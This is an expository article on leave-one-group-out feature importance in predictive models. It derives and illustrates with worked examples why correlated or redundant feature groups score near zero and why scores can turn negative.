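# Leave-One-Group-Out Importance When Features Are Correlated

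## What the score measures and how it is computed

Leave-one-group-out (LOGO) importance measures how much a group of input features contributes to a predictive model. To compute it, an analyst removes the group, retrains the model on the remaining features and measures how much worse the new model predicts. Researchers use the score to find out which kinds of information are relevant to an outcome, and organisations can use it to decide whether a data source is worth its cost.

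A bike-rental company might forecast each day's rentals from a calendar and from two weather stations a few streets apart, both recording temperature, humidity and wind. If the company drops either station and retrains, the forecasts stay about as good, because the other station supplies nearly the same readings. Each station therefore scores about zero, although the forecasts would be much worse without any weather data. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, shows a similar effect with real rental records. Temperature was one of the two most important inputs in a model trained on weather and calendar data. When Molnar added an exact copy of the temperature column and retrained the model, both columns scored close to zero.

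The data form a table in which each row is one case (here, a day). One column holds the target, which is the quantity to predict, and every other column is a feature. A feature group is a set of feature columns that the analyst treats as one unit, such as all the readings from one station. A learning algorithm produces a model by training, which means fitting a prediction rule to rows whose target is known. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For numerical targets, it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. Because a model can fit its training rows too closely, analysts compute the loss on test data, which are rows they kept out of training. Retraining means running the algorithm again on the same training rows with some columns removed.

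### The definition and its history

Write $X$ for all the features, $X_{-G}$ for the features outside group $G$, and $Y$ for the target. Let $f$ be the model trained on everything, $f_{-G}$ the model trained without the group, and $L$ the loss. Then

$$\text{LOGO}(G) = E[L(Y, f_{-G}(X_{-G}))] - E[L(Y, f(X))]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over new cases, which the average over test rows estimates. If the full model has a loss of 10 and the reduced model a loss of 12, the group scores 2. A negative score means that the algorithm predicted better without the group.

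The formula measures a group's unique signal, which is the reduction in loss from adding that group when all the others are already available. The weather stations have plenty of predictive information, but hardly any of it is unique. The rest is shared signal, which more than one group can provide.

The single-feature version came first. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017) called it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (a covariate is a feature). They defined it through prediction error alone so that it would still be meaningful if the model was wrong. They train a model on some of the rows, refit it on the same rows without the feature, and compare the absolute errors of the two models on the remaining rows. Backward selection, an already familiar way of pruning a model, amounts to repeatedly computing LOCO and discarding the least useful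 feature.

Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, extended LOCO to groups under the name LOGO and paired it with a mirror image, leave-one-group-in importance, or LOGI:

$$\text{LOGI}(G) = E[L(Y, f_{\text{null}})] - E[L(Y, f_G(X_G))]$$

Here $f_{\text{null}}$ always predicts the target's mean or most common class, and $f_G$ is a model trained on the group alone. LOGI is suitable when there is money for only one source of data, such as one medical device. Each weather station would have a high LOGI and a LOGO near zero.

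In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) describe an R package of the same name that computes both scores. The user supplies a list of groups and chooses "leave-out" for LOGO or "leave-in" for LOGI. A tutorial by mlr-org, the organisation behind the package, simulates a target equal to $2x_1x_2 + x_3$ plus random noise, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ matter only in combination. A small neural network did slightly worse than the constant prediction when trained on $x_1$ alone (a score of −0.20) or $x_2$ alone (−0.13). As a group, the two had a LOGI of 3.39 and a LOGO of 3.23. Leave-in scores can therefore fail to show that two features matter if they are placed in separate groups.

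### The procedure

The analyst first defines the groups. Grouping by source keeps together all the columns from one device, questionnaire or supplier, so the scores can inform practical decisions, such as whether to keep paying for the device. Au and colleagues call this knowledge-driven grouping. In data-driven grouping, an algorithm clusters correlated columns, which is useful in fields like genetics, where correlations are high and natural groups may be lacking. Clustering is especially useful when shared signal is a concern, because columns that can replace each other end up in the same group and are removed together. However, a cluster may mix columns from several sources and not correspond to anything that someone could buy or switch off. Some columns belong together under either scheme, such as the yes/no columns that encode a single category or the lagged copies of one time series.

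Every model has to use the same data splits. If the full model were tested on easier rows than the reduced model, the difference in loss would partly reflect the rows. A single split into training and test data takes little compute, and the confidence intervals that Lei and colleagues proposed for average scores rely on one. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the rows into k parts and tests on each part in turn, training on the others. Every row serves as test data once, so an unlucky division affects the score less. Au and colleagues recommend some resampling of this kind for LOGO, and there is little reason not to follow them unless training takes a great deal of compute.

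Then the analyst trains the full model on each split. Its loss enters every group's score, so a bad training run distorts all of them. The mlr-org tutorial shows this, apparently by accident. The noise in its simulated target has a variance of 0.25, so no model can expect a lower squared error than that. The neural network trained on all five features reached only 1.64, and two features of pure noise scored −0.77 and −0.57. In a second run on the same split, they scored +0.53 and +0.69, and all five features' scores rose by between 1.0 and 1.3. A similar shift in every score would be expected if the second full model had simply trained better. Averaging over 30 refits of each reduced model did not prevent this because, according to its source code, *Williamson's Variable Importance Measure (WVIM)*, the package trains the full model once per split and repeats only the reduced ones. With an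 algorithm that has a random element, it is safer to repeat the full model as well.

The analyst then deletes one group's columns from the training and test rows, retrains the model, puts the columns back and repeats the process for the next group. The analyst must also decide whether to retune the hyperparameters, the settings that an algorithm does not learn from the training rows by itself, such as the depth of a decision tree. Molnar's chapter leaves this choice open. Keeping the full model's settings takes little computation and holds the new models close to the old one. Retuning for every group takes far more computation but is more informative about the data, since settings chosen for the full table may suit a smaller one badly, and the resulting loss would count towards the group's importance. Lei and colleagues retuned in a simulation with 200 rows and 500 features, of which five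 mattered. They used the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero, and it kept 17 features. They refitted the model without each of these in turn, choosing the penalty afresh by cross-validation each time. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero. Any tuning has to use only the training rows, or the test loss will look better than it should.

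The next step is to subtract the full model's loss from the reduced model's loss. If the analyst measures accuracy, where higher is better, the order has to be reversed. Accuracy is easy to explain, but it changes only when a prediction crosses from one class to another. Suppose that removing a group lowers the probability a model gives to the right class from 0.95 to 0.60. In a two-class problem, accuracy stays the same, while the log loss (minus the logarithm of that probability) rises from 0.05 to 0.51. A loss is usually the better choice for detecting small contributions. Some software also offers the ratio of the two losses, which gives a useless group a score of 1 instead of 0.

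Finally, the analyst averages the differences over splits and repeats. The whole procedure can require many model fits. With ten groups, five folds and xplainfi's default of 30 refits, the analyst must fit five full models and 1,500 reduced ones. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of feature selection methods, uses only one refit per feature and split, with the fast tree-based algorithm LightGBM, and still describes LOCO as computationally demanding when there are many features. Grouping reduces the number of refits because there are fewer groups than columns.

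### Removing a group without retraining

An obvious saving is to keep the full model and feed it test rows in which the group's columns hold a constant, such as zero or the column's mean. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, call this dropout (a different thing from the training technique of that name) and work out what it measures in a linear model. Let

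$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \varepsilon$$

where the two features have mean zero, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. With $X_1$ set to its mean, the old model predicts $\beta_2 X_2$ and misses the whole contribution of $X_1$. Its squared error rises by $\beta_1^2\sigma^2$. A retrained model can use $X_2$ as a stand-in. Its coefficient on $X_2$ moves from $\beta_2$ to $\beta_2 + \rho\beta_1$, and the error rises only by $\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, which is the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ cannot predict. For $\beta_1 = \sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, that is a rise of 1 without retraining and 0.19 with it.

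Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. The first is how heavily an existing model depends on $X_1$, which matters if a sensor might fail tomorrow. The second is how much worse prediction would be if nobody had collected $X_1$. A score computed without retraining also depends on which of two interchangeable features the model uses. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) notes that a trained model can completely ignore an informative feature when it is redundant. If the rental company's model happened to get all its weather information from the first station, blanking the second would change nothing and blanking the first would ruin the forecasts. After retraining, both stations would score about zero.

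The shortcut of setting a group's features to constants can also produce rows unlike any in the training data, such as a July day with one thermometer at zero and its neighbour at 30 degrees. The measured loss then depends on how the model behaves far from its training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) make this argument about altered feature values in general in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. Retraining without the group avoids the problem because the model is trained and tested only on combinations of values that actually occur.

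Several methods try to approximate the result of retraining with less computation. Gao and colleagues replace full retraining of a wide neural network with a linear correction to its existing parameters. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, start from the full model and train it for a small number of further steps with the group blanked out, which corrects much of the poor fit that dropout leaves. Minipatch ensembles avoid refitting by training many small models, each on a random subset of rows and columns, and averaging the models trained without feature j to get the prediction "without feature j". *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (LOCO-AdaMP, 2026) says that LOCO requires essentially no extra computation once such an ensemble exists, but that drawing columns uniformly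 at random can make the ensemble predict much worse when only a few of many features carry information.

### Groups that share columns

In real data, groups often overlap. For example, a genetic position can be part of both a binding site and an exposed surface. The usual rule is to remove a feature that belongs to two groups whenever either group is removed. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) applies this rule in a simulation with 800 independent features in 14 groups. Every predictive feature belonged to at least two of the first three groups. Refitting without each group in turn gave scores between 0.052 and 0.054 for those three groups and close to zero for the other 11.

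The three groups shared their signal and still scored high, while the weather stations scored low. This is because removing one overlapping group also takes the shared columns away from the others, whereas removing the first station leaves the second station's readings in the table. Au and colleagues warn that groups with the same or highly correlated features may all receive high scores. For LOGO, this warning applies to groups that list the same columns. Groups whose columns are only correlated tend to score low, as they did in the simulation by Au and colleagues.

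In the minipatch version of Zhao and Williamson's experiment, all three groups received the same score, 0.0801. The reduced prediction for group 1 could use only small models trained on none of its columns. Because the groups overlap, this excluded every model that had drawn group 2 or group 3, so the reduced prediction also lost the predictive block found only in those two groups. That probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.080 and 0.053. It also means that overlapping groups can receive identical scores because of which models the method excludes.

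In xplainfi, the function *check groups* (2026) prints a warning when a column appears in more than one group, but it does not stop the computation. In a code comment, a developer leaves open whether overlap is "an error or just weird". Where the grouping allows it, putting the shared columns in their own group is a cleaner solution.

### Intrinsic and fitted importance

The formula for LOGO contains two trained models, and a different algorithm would have produced different ones. Behind the computed score there is accordingly a second quantity. Replace $f$ by the best possible predictor from all the features and $f_{-G}$ by the best possible predictor from the features outside $G$. The difference in their expected loss is the group's intrinsic importance, a property of the population from which the data come. It can never be negative, because the best predictor from all the features is free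 to ignore $G$. Fitted importance is the score of the models that the analyst actually trained. It depends on the algorithm, its settings and the sample, and it can fall below zero. (Zhao and Williamson call it "extrinsic".)

In another of Zhao and Williamson's simulations, a yes/no outcome depended on two of 60 features, each with an intrinsic importance of 0.071. Refitting gave an average estimate of 0.072 with logistic regression, which matched the way the data were generated, 0.062 with ordinary linear regression and 0.059 with a random forest. A minipatch ensemble of deliberately weak forests gave 0.036, so a feature can look about half as important as it is because the algorithm makes poor use of it.

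No one can be certain of having trained the best possible predictor, but strong algorithms get closer to it. The R package vimp combines many kinds of model into one ensemble for this purpose. Burk and colleagues compare it with their own package, xplainfi, which leaves the choice of algorithm to the user, so its scores can represent either quantity. The literature also uses the name LOCO for both. *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency* (2025) defines it as a population quantity, while *LOCO-AdaMP* defines it for one specific trained model. A published score is hard to interpret unless it is reported with the algorithm, the tuning and the number of training rows.

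## Why a group scores near zero when another group carries the same signal

A group's intrinsic importance depends on how strongly the best predictor responds to the group and how well the remaining features predict its values. If the remaining features nearly determine those values, the score is close to zero, however much the group matters to the target. A short derivation with squared-error loss shows why.

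### The population formula

Under squared error, the best predictor is an average. Let $\mu(X)$ be the mean of $Y$ among cases with features $X$, and let $\mu_{-G}(X_{-G})$ be the mean of $Y$ among cases that agree on everything outside group $G$. The target splits into $Y = \mu(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero whatever the features are. The error of the reduced predictor is then

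$$Y - \mu_{-G}(X_{-G}) = \varepsilon + \big(\mu(X) - \mu_{-G}(X_{-G})\big)$$

Squaring this and averaging over cases gives the noise variance plus the average squared gap between the two predictors. The cross term vanishes because the noise averages zero at every value of $X$. The full predictor's loss is the noise variance alone, so subtracting it leaves only the gap. The reduced predictor is also the average of $\mu(X)$ over all cases that agree outside $G$, and the average squared distance from such a mean is a variance. So

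$$\text{LOGO}(G) = E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-G}(X_{-G}))^2\big] = E\big[\text{Var}(\mu(X) \mid X_{-G})\big]$$

The last expression measures how much the best prediction still varies among cases with the same values outside $G$, averaged over the population. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) give this formula in *Feature Importance* and point out that it equals the upper Sobol index, an older quantity from the analysis of computer simulations. For the first weather station, this variation is tiny because its readings can barely vary once the second station's readings are fixed.

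Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) prove in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that the score is zero exactly when the full and reduced predictors agree on practically every case. This happens if the best predictor does not respond to the group at all, or if it responds strongly but the other features determine everything it uses from the group.

A group that scores zero under squared error may also still affect something other than the mean. Suppose humidity did not change the expected number of rentals but made the daily numbers more erratic. Humidity would score zero even if no other feature was related to it. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, show that a zero implies full irrelevance given the other features only if the loss evaluates the whole predicted distribution, as log loss does, and the models are flexible enough to represent the true distribution.

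### The linear case and a worked example

In a linear model, $\mu(X) = \sum_j \beta_j X_j$. Once all the other features are fixed, only the term $\beta_j X_j$ can vary, so the score of a single feature is

$$\text{LOGO}(X_j) = \beta_j^2 \; E\big[(X_j - \nu_j(X_{-j}))^2\big]$$

where $\nu_j$ is the best prediction of $X_j$ from the other features. The second factor is the leftover variance, meaning the part of the feature's variance that the others cannot predict. It has nothing to do with the target. For a group with several columns, the same rule applies to the sum of the group's terms: its score is the variance of that sum after predicting it from the features outside the group. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the influence of this factor "correlation distortion", because it changes the score of a feature whose coefficient has stayed the same.

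An example with three features shows the size of the effect. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), let $A$ and $B$ have correlation $\rho$, let $C$ be independent of both, and let

$$Y = A + B + C + \text{noise}$$

$A$ and $B$ could be the two weather stations, each summarized as one number, and $C$ the calendar. As in the two-feature model earlier, a retrained model can use either of $A$ and $B$ as a stand-in for the other, so removing just one of them raises the error by only $1 - \rho^2$. Nothing can stand in for $C$, so removing it always raises the error by 1. Removing $A$ and $B$ together raises the error by the variance of $A + B$, which is $2 + 2\rho$.

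| Correlation of A and B | LOGO of A (same for B) | LOGO of C | LOGO of A and B as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 1 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 1 | 3.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 1 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The score of $A$ falls slowly at first as its correlation with $B$ rises. At a correlation of 0.5 it keeps three quarters of its value, and at about 0.71 it keeps half. A single other group can push the score close to zero only if it is nearly a duplicate. The joint score, from removing $A$ and $B$ together, rises with the correlation because the two increasingly move together and their effects add up. The two separate scores sum to a fraction $1 - \rho$ of the joint score, which is 5% at a correlation of 0.95.

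At that correlation, the three features together explain a variance of 4.9. A model without $A$ still explains 4.8025, or 98% of it, while a model without both $A$ and $B$ explains 1, or about 20%. Removing $A$ raises the score of $B$ from 0.0975 to 3.8025. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* therefore advises analysts to discard one feature at a time and recompute all the scores after each removal.

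Correlation also distorts rankings. If $C$ has a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 1, it scores 0.16, which is still more than $A$ scores at a correlation of 0.95. Yet a one-unit change in $A$ moves the prediction two and a half times as far as the same change in $C$. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, use a model of the same form to criticise measures that condition on the other features. In their view, the importance of $A$ in an additive model should be the variance of its own term, which is 1 here at any correlation. They are especially concerned about cases where someone could later control the two inputs separately, because a correlation in the training data would then be a poor guide to what each input can do.

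### A closed form for many correlated features

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, work out the score when a feature has many partners. They build each of $p$ features from its own independent standard normal variable plus $\Delta$ times everyone else's, with $\Delta$ between 0 and 1, so every pair is equally correlated. Instead of deleting a column, they shuffle it in the training data and refit, which makes it useless to the new model. They also take the square root of the rise in squared error. For a positive coefficient, the result is

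$$\sqrt{\text{LOCO}_i} = \beta_i (1-\Delta)\sqrt{1+c}$$

Here $c$ is what they call the coefficient of absorption. When feature $i$ becomes useless, the coefficient of every other feature rises by $c\beta_i$.

The derivation treats the estimated coefficients as equal to the true ones. It also assumes that the remaining features absorb the lost coefficient equally, and it relies on a conjectured value for $c$:

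$$c = \frac{2\Delta + (p-2)\Delta^2}{1 + (2p-4)\Delta + (p^2-3p+3)\Delta^2}$$

Bladen and colleagues derived this value by working backwards from a relationship with t-statistics that they expected to hold, then found no visible bias when they compared it with simulations. Ordinary least squares gives the same value. In the population regression of the dropped feature on the other $p-1$ features, symmetry makes all the coefficients equal, and their common value is $c$. Equal absorption and the conjecture are therefore both correct for this design, and the square of the closed form is again $\beta^2$ times the leftover variance.

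With many features, $\sqrt{1+c}$ is close to 1, so the score is roughly $\beta_i(1-\Delta)$ and falls almost in a straight line as $\Delta$ grows. With two features, the correlation is $2\Delta/(1+\Delta^2)$ rather than $\Delta$, so $\Delta = 0.5$ means a correlation of 0.8. With 12 features, the same $\Delta$ means a correlation of 0.93. Taking the square root also makes the decline look milder. At a correlation of 0.95, $A$ scores 0.31 on this scale, compared with 0.0975 on the ordinary scale.

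The relationship with t-statistics is useful for anyone who knows regression tables. A t-statistic is a coefficient divided by its standard error, and Bladen and colleagues show that

$$t_i = \sqrt{\text{LOCO}_i}\,\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\text{Var}(\varepsilon)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows. Both quantities shrink for the same reason: a feature with little leftover variance gives the regression little to work with when it separates that feature's effect from the others'. (Their matching formula for permutation importance contains no such damping.) But the t-statistic grows with the number of rows and the LOCO score does not. With a noise variance of 1 and 101 rows, $A$ in the example has a t-statistic of about 3.1 and $C$ has one of 10. With 10,001 rows, $A$ reaches 31, while its score is still 0.0975. A feature can be overwhelmingly significant and nearly dispensable at once, because significance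 concerns whether it adds anything and the score concerns how much.

Bladen and colleagues compared the formula with simulated data for 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 rows. Scores from linear regression followed the formula closely, except that they were too high when there were few rows and many features. Multiplying the formula by $\sqrt{n/(n-p)}$ removed that discrepancy.

### Signal that no pairwise correlation reveals

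In real tables, a group may be redundant even if it resembles no other single group, because several groups together can reconstruct it. Let $Z_1$ to $Z_{25}$ be independent standard normal features, let $D = (Z_1 + \dots + Z_{25})/5$ be another feature, and let $Y = D + \text{noise}$. The correlation of $D$ with each $Z$ is only 0.2, and the $Z$s are uncorrelated with one another. Removing $D$ does not worsen predictions, because a retrained model can add up the $Z$s. Removing any one $Z$ does not worsen them either, because $D$ is still there. All 26 features therefore score zero, although together they predict everything that can be predicted about $Y$. A table of pairwise correlations would not reveal this redundancy, so the analyst has to check how well all the other features jointly predict the one in question.

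*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) reports a similar result with real data. The task was to predict median house prices in Californian districts from features that included longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Ocean proximity was a useful predictor on its own but had a low LOCO score. Longitude and latitude together determine a district's distance from the ocean, although neither does alone.

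Redundancy can also be nonlinear. Du and colleagues consider two uncorrelated columns, one holding a variable $U$ that is symmetric around zero and the other holding $U^2$. If $Y = U^2 + \text{noise}$, removing either column does not increase the best predictor's error, so both score zero. If $Y = U^2 + U + \text{noise}$, the column with $U^2$ still scores zero, but the column with $U$ scores $\text{Var}(U)$, because $U^2$ does not determine the sign of $U$. One group can thus make another redundant without the reverse being true.

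A group's score depends on the algorithm. Linear regression cannot square a column, so in the first of these cases, with a standard normal $U$, removing the $U^2$ column would raise the model's error by 2. The fitted importance is then as high as it could be, even though the intrinsic importance is zero. A flexible algorithm is therefore more likely to give low scores to groups with nonlinear overlap, while a simple one may give such a group a high score even though a more flexible algorithm could recover its signal from the other groups.

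### Correlation without shared signal

It would be a mistake to conclude that correlated groups always share their signal. Keep $A$ and $B$ at a correlation of 0.95 and change one sign, so that

$$Y = A - B + \text{noise}$$

The target now depends on the small difference between two nearly identical quantities. Someone who knows only $A$ expects $B$ to be $0.95A$, and so expects the difference to be $0.05A$. The variance of this expected difference, 0.0025, is the LOGI of $A$. The LOGO of $A$ is still 0.0975, as in the original example, because the formula squares the coefficient and so its sign has no effect.

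| At a correlation of 0.95 | Y = A + B + C + noise | Y = A − B + noise |
|---|---|---|
| LOGI of A | 3.8025 | 0.0025 |
| LOGO of A | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Variance that all features explain | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Share of it lost without A | 2% | 97.5% |

The same score can mean that a group is almost unnecessary or that nearly all of the predictable variation depends on it, so a score that looks tiny should at least be compared with the total variation that all the features explain together.

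König and colleagues explain the difference by splitting a LOCO score into the feature's standalone value and a term for its cooperation with the rest. When there are no interactions, the cooperation term is

$$-\big(\text{cross-predictability} + 2\,\text{Cov}\big)$$

Cross-predictability measures how much of each side's effect the other side could predict, and it is never negative. The covariance is between the two sides' effects on the target. For $A$ against the rest, cross-predictability is 1.805 in both columns of the table. In the first column, the effects reinforce each other and twice the covariance is +1.9, so cooperation is −1.805 − 1.9 = −3.705, which cancels nearly all of the standalone value. In the second column, twice the covariance is −1.9, so cooperation is −1.805 + 1.9 = +0.095. The features overlap equally in both columns, but in the second, their effects on the target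 cancel unless the model sees both.

In their classroom example, doing the homework adds four points to an exam result and attending a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone has no predictive value, because students who attended and students who did not both gain three points on average. Attendance becomes informative once the model includes homework, and removing it then lowers the explained variance from 3 to 2.25.

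The same paper finds both patterns in a dataset of about 6,500 wines rated for quality. Citric acidity was among the best standalone predictors, but its LOCO score made it look irrelevant, mostly because it shared its contribution with volatile acidity. Residual sugar and density had the highest LOCO scores. They are positively correlated, because sugar makes wine denser, but they have opposite effects on quality, like $A$ and $B$ in the second example.

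Interactions can mask redundancy between features. König and colleagues construct a target $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ with a correlation of 0.5 between the two features. The gain from the interaction exactly offsets the loss from redundancy, so each feature accounts for half of the explained variance, whether measured alone or by removal. Two independent features with no interaction would give the same figures. Correlation can even raise a score. If $Y = W^2Z^2 + \text{noise}$ and both features are standard normal, the formula gives $W$ a score of 6 at zero correlation and 16.5 at a correlation of 0.71, but zero when the features are perfect copies. For linear models with fixed coefficients, correlation can only lower the score.

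### The separate bias of random forests

The effects described so far are properties of the population and would persist with unlimited data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can add a further error. Verdinelli and Wasserman demonstrate this with a score that correlation should not affect. They divide LOCO by the leftover variance, which gives $\beta^2$ in a linear model. In the three-feature example, the normalised score of $A$ would be 0.0975/0.0975 = 1.

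Verdinelli and Wasserman simulated $Y = 5W - 2(Z_1 + \dots + Z_{20}) + \text{noise}$, with the same correlation $\rho$ between all pairs of features. The square root of the normalised score for $W$ should be 5 whatever the correlation. Standard random forests gave estimates that were too low and fell closer to zero as the correlation increased. Three R packages had the same problem, which Verdinelli and Wasserman attribute to overfitting. Their remedy, which they call a residual forest, is to fit a linear regression first and then train the forest on its residuals. This brought the estimates close to the true value.

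The signs of the coefficients in this simulation probably matter as well. The covariance between $W$ and the target is $5 - 40\rho$, which is negative for any correlation above 0.125. At a correlation of 0.5, cases with a high $W$ tend to have a much lower $Y$, although $W$ itself raises $Y$. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time and would need to split on all 20 $Z$s before the true effect of $W$ became visible. Bladen and colleagues note that tree-based methods tend to understate the importance of correlated features when coefficients and correlations have opposite signs, and to overstate it when the signs agree. In their own simulations, where all the coefficients were equal and positive, forests scored below the theoretical value at low $\Delta$ but above it at high $\Delta$, so the downward bias is a real risk but not a general rule.

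A group may score low in a forest because other features carry the same signal or because the forest failed to learn the group's effect. Repeating the analysis with a residual forest or a different algorithm helps distinguish these explanations.

### Dispensable, uninformative or unused

Researchers disagree about whether the near-zero score of a redundant group is a defect. In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) call it a bias, though they grant that it may be acceptable in some applications. They propose a "decorrelated" score, which is the value LOCO would take if the group were independent of the other features and everything else stayed the same. For $A$, this score would be 1 at any correlation short of perfect. Like blanking a group's columns, however, it requires predictions for unrealistic combinations of features. At a correlation of 0.95, if $A =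 2$ and $B = -2$, the difference between them is more than 12 standard deviations from its mean. In one of their later simulations, the decorrelated score was far too low for this reason. They describe correcting for correlation as "a Faustian bargain" and end up recommending the normalised LOCO as the simplest and most reliable choice.

If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are always equal, $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $Y = X_2 + \text{noise}$ describe the same data, so no analysis of those data can establish which column $Y$ depends on. Verdinelli and Wasserman hold that the importance of such a feature cannot be estimated. A LOGO score of zero for each column is still correct, but it measures only how much worse predictions would be without that column.

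People often want the answer to that narrower question. Du and colleagues consider LOCO well suited to selecting features, acquiring data and compressing a dataset, where a second copy of the same information is a waste. A score of zero is enough reason for the bike-rental company to cancel its contract with either weather station, provided that it keeps the other. In a summary of work by Fiona Ewald and colleagues, MCML (2025), a German research centre for machine learning, explains that medical researchers may want to know whether a biomarker still helps once they have accounted for all the other available measurements. A biomarker that only duplicates a routine blood test should score low for that purpose.

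A group can have a LOGO near zero and still carry signal. In the example, $A$ alone explains 3.8025 of the 4.9 that all three features explain together, but its LOGO is 0.0975. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out the opposite weakness in standalone value, which can be substantial for a variable that is merely correlated with the real signal and adds nothing to the other features. If the target were $B + C + \text{noise}$, $A$ would still explain 0.9025 on its own, but its LOGO would be exactly zero.

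A score of zero is also poor evidence that the model does not use the group. In the example, the full model has a coefficient of 1 on $A$ at every correlation, even where the score of $A$ is close to zero. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a feature is irrelevant given the other features exactly when it is absent from the prediction function. The main conditions are that the features determine the outcome without noise and that the other features do not determine the one in question. The second condition fails when another group carries a perfect copy of the signal. If the copy is only close, the score is not exactly zero, but it can easily be small enough for someone to round it to zero.

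## Why the score can fall below zero, and how to read it

Groups that add little to the others often get negative LOGO scores. These scores result from how the analyst trained or tested the models, because intrinsic importance cannot be negative when the best predictor need not use the group. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) point out in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* that this holds by construction for any performance measure, including squared error, log loss and accuracy.

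### The excess-risk identity

Trained models are not the best possible predictors. A model's excess risk is how much higher its expected loss is than that of the best predictor using the same features. Write $R$ for expected loss on new cases, $f$ and $f_{-G}$ for the two trained models, and $\mu$ and $\mu_{-G}$ for the best predictors. Adding and subtracting the losses of the best predictors gives

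$$R(f_{-G}) - R(f) = \big[R(\mu_{-G}) - R(\mu)\big] + \big[R(f_{-G}) - R(\mu_{-G})\big] - \big[R(f) - R(\mu)\big]$$

In words, fitted importance equals intrinsic importance, plus the excess risk of the reduced model, minus the excess risk of the full model. Under squared error, each excess risk is the average squared distance between the trained model and the best predictor, so

$$\text{fitted} - \text{intrinsic} = E\big[(f_{-G} - \mu_{-G})^2\big] - E\big[(f - \mu)^2\big]$$

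Zhao and Williamson derive this identity to show that the two kinds of importance converge when both models approach their best predictors. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) gives the same result for linear models with Gaussian features and proves that the gap shrinks in proportion to the number of training rows.

For a redundant group, the intrinsic term is zero and only the two excess risks remain. The full model usually has the larger excess risk because estimating more from the same rows adds variance, which makes the group's expected score negative.

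A score can also be higher than the intrinsic importance. In the earlier example, $D$ was the sum of 25 independent features divided by five, and its intrinsic importance was zero. A decision tree can split on $D$ directly but needs many splits to rebuild it from the 25 columns, so removing $D$ would raise the reduced model's excess risk and give $D$ a positive score.

### A worked case with least squares

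For ordinary least squares there is an exact formula. Suppose that the features are Gaussian, the true relationship is linear and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. With $n$ training rows and $p$ features, the expected excess risk is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 p}{n - p - 1}$$

provided that $n > p + 1$. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) credits the result to Breiman and Freedman, and Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, give a short proof. For a given table of training features $\mathbf{X}$, the errors in the estimated coefficients have covariance $\sigma^2(\mathbf{X}^\top\mathbf{X})^{-1}$. Averaged over training tables, the inverse equals $\Sigma^{-1}/(n-p-1)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features. The prediction error weights the coefficient errors by $\Sigma$, which cancels $\Sigma^{-1}$ and leaves one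 unit for each of the $p$ features.

Take 100 training rows, a noise variance of 1 and 30 features, of which 10 form a redundant group. The full model has an excess risk of 30/69 and the reduced model 20/79, so the group's expected score is 20/79 − 30/69, or about −0.18. More training rows bring it closer to zero:

| Training rows | Excess risk, 30 features | Excess risk, 20 features | Expected score of the redundant group |
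|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.579 | 0.690 | −0.889 |
| 100 | 0.435 | 0.253 | −0.182 |
| 200 | 0.178 | 0.112 | −0.066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0310 | 0.0204 | −0.0105 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | −0.0010 |

With many rows, the score is close to $-\sigma^2 k/n$ for a group of $k$ columns.

Correlation does not appear in the formula. Ten columns of pure noise and ten slightly noisy copies of other columns have the same expected score if neither adds anything to the rest. A negative score therefore cannot tell an analyst whether a group is uninformative or merely redundant. (Exact copies are a special case. They leave the predictions of least squares unchanged, so they score exactly zero.)

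Even a group with some unique signal can have a negative expected score. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate the break-even point for a model that uses $r$ of $d$ dimensions. The smaller model predicts better on average only if the signal it loses is below

$$\frac{\sigma^2(d-r)}{n-d-1}$$

In the example with 100 rows, the limit is 10/69, or 0.145. A group with an intrinsic importance of 0.1 is below this limit, so its expected score would be −0.056. The expected score would be positive only with more than 131 training rows.

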